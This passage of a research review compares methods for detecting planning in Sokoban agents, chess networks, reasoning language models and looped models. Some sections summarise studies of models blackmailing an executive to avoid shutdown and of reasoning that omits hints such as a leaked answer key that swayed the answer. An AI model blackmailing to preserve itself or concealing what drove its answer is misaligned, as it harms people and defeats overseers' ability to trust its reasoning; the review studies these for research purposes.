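In other tasks, the network still contains the right information when its answer is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials with wrong answers. In Brauer and colleagues' filler experiments, intermediate results were decodable about as often before wrong answers as before right ones, and the two rates usually differed by no more than 7 percentage points. Not all of these cases are overrides, since a model may have the parts of an answer and never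 combine them.

### One position or 64 squares

The lens also covers less of a language model than of Leela. Leela's output step uses the vectors of all 64 squares, so the lens uses all of them at whichever layer it is applied to. In a language model, the output step uses only the vector at the last position, so the lens cannot detect an answer stored at an earlier token until attention moves it to that position.

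Datta and colleagues' probes of Qwen2.5-3B were reliably more than 80% accurate at the end of the word but consistently less than 80% accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. If the lens finds no correct answer at the end of the prompt, the model may have failed to compute it or failed to move it there. Researchers can also apply the lens to earlier positions, but the vectors there normally help predict the tokens that follow them, so an answer stored there may not appear as a likely next token.

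None of these language-model tasks requires a plan, so they show at most that a model can override an answer. Unused rhyme information at the line break is a different case, because the model can still rhyme by another route. A closer parallel would be a couplet that fails to rhyme although a suitable word was active at the line break. The lens might miss that word, since it reads out the next token and the planned word comes several tokens later. In chess, the lens likewise shows only the move Leela would play now, so researchers still need probes or patching to find the third move.

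## Testing whether written reasoning does the planning

When a language model reasons in writing, readers can find its plan without a probe. For example, the model may write that it will first convert a number to decimal and then count its binary digits. But the written plan may not determine the answer, so researchers change or remove parts of the text to see whether the answer changes. They also check whether the activations already contain the answer before the text reaches it.

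These tests benefit from the fact that an ordinary transformer's activations depend only on the text so far. If two runs have the same text up to a certain sentence, they also have the same activations up to that point, so any systematic difference afterwards must come from what the model writes next. The DRC agent lacks this property because it can see the same board twice with different plans in its state.

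### When the text has to carry the work

Some calculations have no known shortcut that avoids doing the steps in order. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating this a thousand times, since each squaring needs the previous result. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. They also proved that if it first writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In their experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers.

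The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular question needs written steps, and a task can look more serial than it is. For example, a network doesn't need one step per digit to decide whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the network can combine the digits in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes log₂ n layers for n digits, so ten layers would be enough for about 1,000.

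Actual models still rely on written steps for this task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports near-random accuracy when models answer such questions directly. With written reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the task counts through the digits one by one. A probe gave the correct final answer a probability of 51%, which is chance, after the second-to-last digit and 97% after the last. At the second-to-last digit, the model had the whole string in its prompt and needed only one more small step, but the probe could not find the result of that step.

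Whether a model needs written reasoning to solve a problem therefore depends on the model as well as the task. The theorem covers problems that, as they get larger, eventually need more layers than any fixed number, while a direct-answer test shows what one model has learned to do without writing. In Sokoban, the equivalent test is to wipe the agent's state before every move, which Guez and colleagues did to find levels that need memory.

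### Cutting the reasoning short

A more detailed test stops the model partway through its reasoning and asks for an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for three open models, on mathematics, logic and science questions. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence only a little. After sentence i, they recorded the probability pᵢ of the model's top answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, the commitment boundary.

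The rise was usually abrupt. On 500 mathematics problems, the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, while gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23%. After the boundary, the answer hardly changed, although the models often went on to express doubt and check their work.

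An abrupt rise can depend on many earlier sentences. In the digit-counting task, the answer appears only after the last digit, but it depends on every count before that. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where early stopping misses the decisive sentence. Asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, a model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal, which led to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. If researchers force an answer right after sentence 13, the sentence seems to have no effect, because the model has not yet done the conversion. When they let the model continue, its chance of ending with the correct answer rises sharply.

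Giving the Sokoban agent fewer thinking steps is the equivalent of cutting written reasoning short. Results from the corridor levels are hard to interpret in the same way. The agent's plan for the near box changes when the path reaches the entrance, but every earlier extension of the path was also necessary.

### Inserting errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that how much the models relied on the text varied greatly between tasks. Scalena and colleagues used a similar test to compare the text before and after the commitment boundary. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 in either direction, then asked the model for the answer again.

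| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding errors after the boundary less harmful than errors before it. With errors after the boundary, the model could still read the intact reasoning before it. The researchers tested errors before the boundary only with all the later text removed, which left the model no correct version to use. A third condition, with errors before the boundary and the original text after it, would show whether the model can recover the answer from the later text alone.

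A model given a finished solution might copy its stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Of the problems they eventually solved, they could answer fewer than 5% after writing only the first step, so they were working towards the answer as they wrote. But when they were given a finished solution with a stated answer, they tended to use that answer rather than follow the steps. Testing a model with errors in a finished solution may therefore reveal little about what the steps did while the model was writing them.

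Inserted text can also fail because the model would never have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which a model acting as an email assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. They wrote some by hand and got others by having the model continue the same text many times until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

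Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, whereas the models' own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases prevented it completely. But handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text immediately after them about as often as the models' own sentences did (64.7% and 67.4% of cases, respectively). This suggests that the models often responded to a handwritten sentence but then returned to their earlier plan.

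Editing a sentence in a language model's written reasoning is the closest match to editing the agent's plan for a square in Sokoban, and the problems are similar. An edit to the agent's state can be too unusual for the network to handle, and the agent tends to return to its old route once researchers stop editing.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

To find out which sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues also had the model write the replacements. They chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something else there. They then compared the final answers:

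importance(S) = D[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The first distribution includes only replacements with a clearly different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little about the sentence's role.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the model had to answer immediately, calculations ranked highest. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines which calculations the model does, and those calculations then produce the answer.

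This is good evidence that a written plan can affect the outcome, but it comes from only ten problems, chosen because the model sometimes failed them. On a problem that a model always solves, this measure would give every sentence low importance, even if the model needs all the steps.

An idea may return later in the reasoning after the sentence stating it is removed. Macar and colleagues therefore kept replacing sentences until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Bush and colleagues faced the same kind of persistence in Sokoban, where they repeated their edits at every time step to keep the agent off its original route.

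Neither experiment shows that the model reads the sentence directly, because the sentence's effect could pass through the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from replacing sentences, at 0.20 on average. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should matter more, the correlation was 0.34.

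### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another test is to give the model a hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt could sway models whose explanations never mentioned the cues. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a leaked answer key.

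The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to a judge model, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The reasoning acknowledged the leaked answer key most often (79.4%) and the supposed earlier choice least often (35.5%).

The rates depend heavily on how they are judged. Young's second method counted a hint as acknowledged if certain keywords appeared and sent the remaining cases to three other judge models. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the first judge. A likely reason is that the first judge had to decide whether the answer *depended* on the hint, while the keyword method required only a mention. The wording of the hints may matter too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used less explicit hints and found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1,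 compared with Young's 74.8%.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. The models answered each question only once without a hint, and on a question they found difficult, any added text might have changed the answer. A chance switch to the hinted option would count as a case where the hint influenced the model and the model didn't mention it.

Reasoning can omit a hint and still determine the answer, which is the more important limitation for planning. Macar and colleagues tested this with 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the response 100 times from each point.

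The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more text. Some increase was inevitable, because all the copied reasoning ended in that answer. But the increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. So the text carried much of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

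A Sokoban agent doesn't explain its moves, so checking whether a language model's written reasoning mentions a hint has no equivalent in the game experiments. Copying part of that reasoning into another prompt is closer to those experiments because it resembles activation patching, with text in place of activations.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also look for the final answer in the activations while the model is still reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers trained probes that use attention to combine activations from the whole text so far. They compared these probes with the answers the model gave when forced to answer early, and with a second model that read only the text and judged whether the reasoning had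 reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could identify it from the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, their accuracy rose at nearly the same rate as the second model's. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided.

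If a probe can read a model's answer early in its reasoning, the model may be able to recall that answer without reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probes at the start of the reasoning were less accurate on almost all tasks than the same model's direct answers. The early signal is therefore better described as a first guess than as the result of a hidden chain of reasoning. The signal can also change as the model reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. The model then identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

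A probe may also detect the option a model is about to name rather than its final answer, because the model's activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by examining moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention an option it would later reject. On an artificial reasoning task, probes identified the upcoming option with 96.6% accuracy but the final answer with only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18.2% at 16 tokens before the answer to 85.7% at one token before.

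Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like Boppana and colleagues'. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe was not just computing the correct answer itself. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference caused the reversal. The early answers on MMLU are therefore probably real, but a probe result on another task needs the same check.

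A model could more plausibly decide before it starts reasoning when the choice takes little computation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. Here the written reasoning seems partly to explain a decision the model was already leaning towards.

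Early answer decoding corresponds to measuring the quality of the Sokoban agent's plan after each tick, since both track how a prediction of later behaviour improves over time. But a choice among four options is only two bits, much less information than a Sokoban plan for the whole board. A probe that finds the answer "B" doesn't show how the model will reach it. When *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* probed for the text itself, accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, except in highly regular tasks such as counting digits.

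### What makes a model write "wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Hmm" and then check a step or try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before such interruptions and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it write "wait" more often.

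The researchers obtained nearly the same direction from the original Llama model, which had no reasoning training, but it had no such effect there. Training therefore seems to have given an existing representation a new role. The direction does not directly promote the word "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract. But it was also active in many places without an interruption, and some interruptions occurred without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

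Later work suggests that a model's confidence helps determine whether it backtracks. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after a paragraph satisfied the rule, and used the difference to define a direction. On competition mathematics, activity along this direction dropped just before the model backtracked. Steering towards higher value made the model backtrack less, and steering towards lower value made it backtrack more.

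Jiang and colleagues interpret this direction as an estimate of whether the current approach will succeed, but it also responds to other things. When they trained models to prefer an arbitrary word such as "grapefruit", activity along the direction increased on that word. When the models then had to use the word in variable names, they wrote fewer explanatory comments in their code, as if they had become more confident in their solutions.

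Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar direction in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* by asking three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer. The researchers then steered the models just after a proposed answer and measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or a similar word.

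| Model | Change when steering lowers confidence | Change when steering raises confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 percentage points | −22 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +42 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | +40 | −34 |

When the researchers kept steering for the rest of the reasoning, raising confidence shortened the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average and lowering it added about 2,500, with little change in accuracy. This may be partly because most of the backtracking did not change the answer. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, proposed about five to nine times. Without steering, a model's stated confidence was only weakly related to whether it stopped, so other factors must also matter.

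In Boppana and colleagues' data, written changes of course and sudden realisations were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in other responses. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain, but not that its plan has changed.

The models sometimes revise an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that some reasoning passed through one or more confident but temporary answers before the boundary, and that this reasoning was more than twice as long as reasoning that went straight to the final answer. A model that tends to abandon its current approach when its confidence is low would meet Bush and colleagues' criterion of improving a bad plan. None of these steering experiments tests whether the model also searches in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense.

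The closest equivalent in the Sokoban agent is the negative value that erases a blocked path. Reversing it made the agent keep the path, much as steering towards high value makes a language model persist with its approach. The Sokoban signal acts on the squares of one particular path, but nobody has shown that the directions in language models, which make "wait" more likely, determine which earlier step the model will reconsider.

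### Readable text and working state

The Sokoban agent's hidden state must contain whatever the agent remembers of its plan, but researchers have to decode it. Anyone can read a language model's written reasoning, but a given sentence may not affect the answer. The reasoning may also restate an answer the model had already reached, or the answer may depend on a pattern in the text that a reader overlooks.

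The gap is smallest in long serial tasks, where the text has to carry intermediate results. If a model can solve such a task only by writing out its reasoning, and changing an intermediate result changes the answer accordingly, then that part of the text plays the same role as the agent's hidden state.

Researchers also have less control over the text than over the agent's state. In Sokoban, they can write an arbitrary direction into one square and see whether the rest of the route adapts. In written reasoning, a sentence they write themselves may have little effect simply because it is out of place, while replacements the model generates are limited to plans it was already likely to consider.

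## Comparing networks that differ in recurrence or board layout

The Sokoban agent and a large language model differ in recurrence, input layout, training and size. When a method works on one and fails on the other, any of these differences could be the cause. Researchers have also studied networks that differ from the agent or the language model in only one or two respects, which helps narrow down the cause.

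### Sokoban agents with less recurrence

Bush and colleagues trained two variants of their DRC(3,3) agent for 100 million transitions each. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times per move, and DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. Like DRC(3,3), both compute nine layers in sequence per move.

DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Five thinking steps, which add 45 layers of computation in either agent, let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) only 0.8%. DRC(9,1) doesn't repeat any layer within a move, so an agent can benefit from thinking steps without such repetition. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether repetition is a handicap, because DRC(1,9) also has far fewer weights. Both agents keep their state between moves, so DRC(9,1) can still build its plan gradually. It took more moves to arrive at a plan than the other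 two agents.

Probes decoded a plan from both variants, and edits based on those probes redirected both. In DRC(9,1), the probes worked well only in layers 6 to 8 for boxes and layers 8 and 9 for the agent's path. Edits to box routes succeeded far more often in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer 6 changes it. The layer with the most accurate probe may therefore be a poor one to edit.

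Taufeeque and colleagues studied DRC(1,1), which runs one layer once per move. Their box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted the next few pushes well but was worse at distant ones than the probe on DRC(3,3). The plan still became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. DRC(1,1) also paces, and thinking steps removed about 60% of its early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Extra time helped DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions, but it did not help DRC(1,1) do so. Keeping a state between moves is therefore enough for an agent to refine a plan and to pace, but a single layer seems to limit how far ahead the agent can plan.

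### Sokoban agents without recurrence

A ResNet (residual network) runs its stack of layers once per move and keeps no memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks of three convolutions each. A probe that read all the blocks reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Probes that read a single layer reached at most 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

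The ResNet's score of 84.5% is not directly comparable to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), because the ResNet probe used 1,024 numbers per square on medium levels, while the DRC probe used 192 on hard levels. The ResNet's plan did not improve from one move to the next, as expected of a network that computes everything from scratch at each move.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal, but they report only probe evidence for this network. Bush and colleagues tested causality in their own ResNet, which has 24 blocks of two convolutions. Their probes for box movements improved until about the 10th block and those for the agent's movements until about the 16th, which suggests that the network plans the pushes first and the agent's steps afterwards. In one level, the plan in the early layers sends two boxes to the same target. Later layers redirect one of them because the other box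 can't reach any other target.

Edits redirected this agent very reliably in the first block, where the probes were least accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts its plan there and refines it later. Such an early edit may instead work like a change to the board, for instance by making the short route look blocked. Random vectors don't rule this out, because they control only for general disturbance. Edits to the agent's path stayed effective into later blocks than edits to box routes did, which fits the order suggested by the probes.

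| Agent | Layers in sequence per move | Keeps state between moves | Probe decodes a plan | Edits redirect the agent | Thinking steps help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | Yes | Yes, in later layers | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | Yes | Mainly for near moves | No test reported | Yes |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | 27 | No | Yes | No test reported | Impossible |
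| ResNet, 24 blocks | 48 | No | Yes | Yes | Impossible |

A network can therefore form and revise a Sokoban plan in a single pass, and Leela's look-ahead shows something similar in chess. But the ResNets run three to five times as many layers per move as DRC(3,3), so they replace recurrence with depth. A ResNet with nine convolutions would be a fairer comparison with DRC(3,3).

Recurrence helped the agents play better. After 2 billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels and the nine-block ResNet solved 59.4%, although the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared saved versions of the two networks that did equally well on easy levels. Those versions did about equally well on hard levels too, so the advantage was not specific to hard levels.

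### The right label for a plan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. This agent has the same architecture as the Sokoban agent and also plays on a grid, so any difference in the results is probably due to the game itself.

One label that had worked in Sokoban was the side from which the agent will next enter each square, at any later point in the episode. It revealed little here. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves. The probes could predict the directions too, but only if they were also given the activations of neighbouring squares. The decoded plans formed connected paths, often towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on.

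A shorter plan makes sense in a game where ghosts can block any long route. But the evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose this label after others had failed, which makes a good score easier to get. They also did not edit the plan to see whether the agent follows it.

Even in Sokoban, probes can read the plan only if they look for it in the right format. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's state for the whole board to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent apparently represents what will happen on each square rather than an ordered list of its next moves. A researcher who had looked only for a list of moves would have concluded that the agent hardly plans. Negative probe results in language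 models call for the same caution, because nobody knows in advance what format a plan would take there.

### Puzzle solvers that repeat their layers

Some recent networks for Sudoku and mazes allow another comparison, because they keep the board layout but use a different form of recurrence. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and two transformer modules that update their states repeatedly. It learns from solved puzzles and outputs a complete grid, whereas the Sokoban agent learns from rewards and outputs one move at a time.

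*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures on such puzzles. The recurrent transformers, including HRM, steadily reduced the number of wrong cells over 16 steps. A plain transformer and a GRU stayed above 30 wrong cells throughout. The GRU is an older type of recurrent unit, but the paper groups it with the non-recurrent baselines.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model. It compares HRM's behaviour to guessing because most intermediate steps in successful runs stayed near a false solution and made no real progress, and because giving the model several separate attempts at a puzzle improved its accuracy.

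The two results may be compatible. If each puzzle stays wrong for many steps and then becomes correct almost at once, but different puzzles do so at different times, the average number of errors still falls smoothly. The improving F1 scores in Sokoban are also averages, so they cannot rule out such jumps. Individual Sokoban levels, in which the decoded path grows square by square, are better evidence of gradual planning.

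How much the steps matter also depends on the puzzle. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), the states of two such models changed mostly at the start on mazes, but over more steps on Sudoku. Knutson and colleagues argued in 2024 that recurrent networks trained on mazes generalise poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms. *Less is More* (2025) introduced a smaller model that outperforms HRM. It reports that repeating a small network works better than using a larger, deeper one and suggests that the larger network may overfit, but offers no theory to support this explanation.

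### Language models with a loop

Recurrent-depth language models have the recurrence of a DRC agent but no board. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and computes each token as follows:

e = P(x)
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

P is two layers that encode the text x. R is a block of four layers that runs r times, starting from a random state s₀. C is two final layers that turn the last state into probabilities. With r = 32, the unrolled network is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

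Like a DRC agent, Huginn runs the same weights repeatedly and receives the input again each time. But a DRC agent carries its state over to the next move, while Huginn normally starts each token from a new random state, so it can use earlier results only through attention or the written text. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state, the state settled one or two iterations sooner.

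More iterations clearly improve Huginn's answers when it also reasons in writing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 0% with one iteration to 34.8% with 32. The 0% score exaggerates the benefit, because the model almost never ran with a single iteration in training. Geiping and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent version on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the non-recurrent version solved 1.8% of the problems and the recurrent version solved 9.0%. Since the recurrent version does much more computation per token, the difference could come from the added computation rather than from reusing the same layers.

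Without written reasoning, the benefit of extra iterations nearly disappears. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to give only the final answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, and further increases, up to 256, did not improve it. The loop seems to help Huginn write each step of its reasoning but does not replace the written steps.

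Later models benefit even less from repetition. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from four families by measuring how well each iteration predicted the next token of a prompt. Only Huginn improved steadily, from 45.4% to 62.0%, with most of the gain in the first ten of 16 iterations. The basic Ouro models, trained with four iterations, were best after three or four and then declined. Two Ouro models with extra reasoning training became less reliable with further iterations. These figures measure how well the models predict a given text, so they do not show whether the loop helps them solve problems.

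### Looking for steps inside the loop

If a looped model worked through a problem in stages, an intermediate result should appear before the answer. Lu and colleagues looked for this in Huginn using sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They read the model's state after every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through Huginn's final layers. In the 67 suitable sums that the model solved, both numbers rose quickly in the ranking of likely outputs, with the answer ahead from the start. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the answer around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but did not test this.

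The readouts often disagreed. After the last layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". A failure to find the intermediate result may therefore be due to the readout. Huginn also solves only 19% of such sums, so it is a poor model in which to look for a reliable method of calculation.

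Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter model on 2,000 invented facts and asked questions that required linking up to ten of them. The median number of iterations before the answer first ranked top rose from one to four as the chain grew. The intermediate facts never appeared in the logit lens. One fact per iteration would have taken ten iterations, so the model must have combined several facts in each run of its four-layer block. The Sokoban agent likewise needs more thinking time for longer corridors, but probes of that agent also show the unfinished path. Lam-Muir notes that another looped model, DiscoLoop, has readable intermediate facts on two-step questions, so the result may depend on training.

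Most next tokens need little computation. In six of Olszowiec and colleagues' eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were final after one iteration. The leading token switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. Huginn was again the exception. Only 33% of its tokens were final after one iteration, and its leading token switched more often in sums with longer numbers.

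The number of iterations is also a poor measure of how much a task requires planning. Geiping and colleagues ended Huginn's loop once its predictions had nearly stopped changing. With this rule, Huginn ran an average of 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

Olszowiec and colleagues found a possible parallel to Leela's forgotten puzzles. For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the correct token but the last one did not. Some of these predictions were probably lucky guesses, and a majority vote over all iterations never beat the best single iteration.

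Two other studies examined how states change within the loop. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many models each layer settles into its own fixed state, so the loop repeats the same cycle. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used linear maps to translate intermediate states into likely outputs. The maps failed at the boundaries between Ouro's iterations and beyond about two iterations in Huginn. Reading a plan from a looped model may therefore require a separate readout for each stage.

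These experiments track an answer, an intermediate result or the next token, whereas the Sokoban probes track a sequence of future steps as it improves. Researchers could run a closer test on couplets by training probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word, applying them after each iteration, and checking whether extra iterations bring the plan closer to what the model later writes.

Editing the plan would also take care in models such as Huginn, which read the prompt again at every iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise 50 times as large as the starting state to such models with little effect, so a single early edit would probably vanish too. Researchers would have to edit a later iteration or repeat the edit, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

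### Reasoning in vectors

Another way to add recurrence is to let a language model reason in vectors before it answers. Hao and colleagues introduced such a model, Coconut, in 2024. Coconut uses the vector from its last layer as the next input in place of a written token (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026). A related model, CODI, first passes the vector through a small additional network. In both, later positions can attend to the earlier vectors.

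This removes the bottleneck of the written token. The last layer's output returns to the first layer, much as it does in a DRC agent, and carries far more than 17 bits of information. Each new vector adds a full pass through the model, so researchers can vary the number of vectors as they vary thinking steps in Sokoban.

Lam-Muir describes the vectors in Coconut and CODI as partly decodable, in contrast to the hidden steps in the small looped model. But partly decodable reasoning is weaker evidence of planning than a decoded Sokoban plan, which researchers can edit to change the agent's behaviour. Geiping and colleagues hoped that reasoning in vectors would let a model explore several directions at once. To establish that a model does this, researchers would have to find at least two alternatives in the same vector and show that removing one changes the model's choice.

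### Board games given as text

In the opposite case, where the task has a board but the network receives text, the network can still build an internal representation of the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and probes could recover the current position from its activations. When the researchers edited the represented position, the model's moves changed to match. In 2024, Karvonen found board representations in a chess-playing language model.

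These experiments decoded the *present* board, so they are not evidence of planning, but they do show how the methods would have to change for a model that reads a list of moves. In Leela, researchers can replace the activations at square h4. In a model that reads moves, the vector at one token can hold information about every square, so researchers first have to find the direction that represents h4 and then change the vector only along that direction. The same problem would arise with probes for future moves.

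Other researchers have used puzzles that are closer to planning. In 2024, Men and colleagues searched for look-ahead in language models that stack blocks, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied transformers that solve mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues say such work often examines how networks represent states or particular concepts, rather than the representations used in planning. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a transformer that searches trees, which gives clearer evidence that a network can work backwards from a goal without recurrence or a board.

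A language model's score on a text version of Sokoban or chess would not show whether the model plans internally. A model that writes out its reasoning might do its planning in the text, and one that answers directly might fail because it misread the board. Researchers would need to check that the model represents the current position correctly before looking for representations of future moves.

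### What each method needs

The table separates what a method strictly requires from the comparisons that would test this properly.

| Method | Needs recurrence? | Needs a board-shaped state? | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving extra computing time | Yes, or some other way to return results to earlier layers | No | Decoding a plan of several steps after each iteration of a looped language model |
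| Probing for future steps | No | No, but a board shows where to look | The same game given as a grid and as text |
| Activation patching | No | No, but the inputs must correspond position by position | The same pairs of positions in a recurrent and a non-recurrent network |
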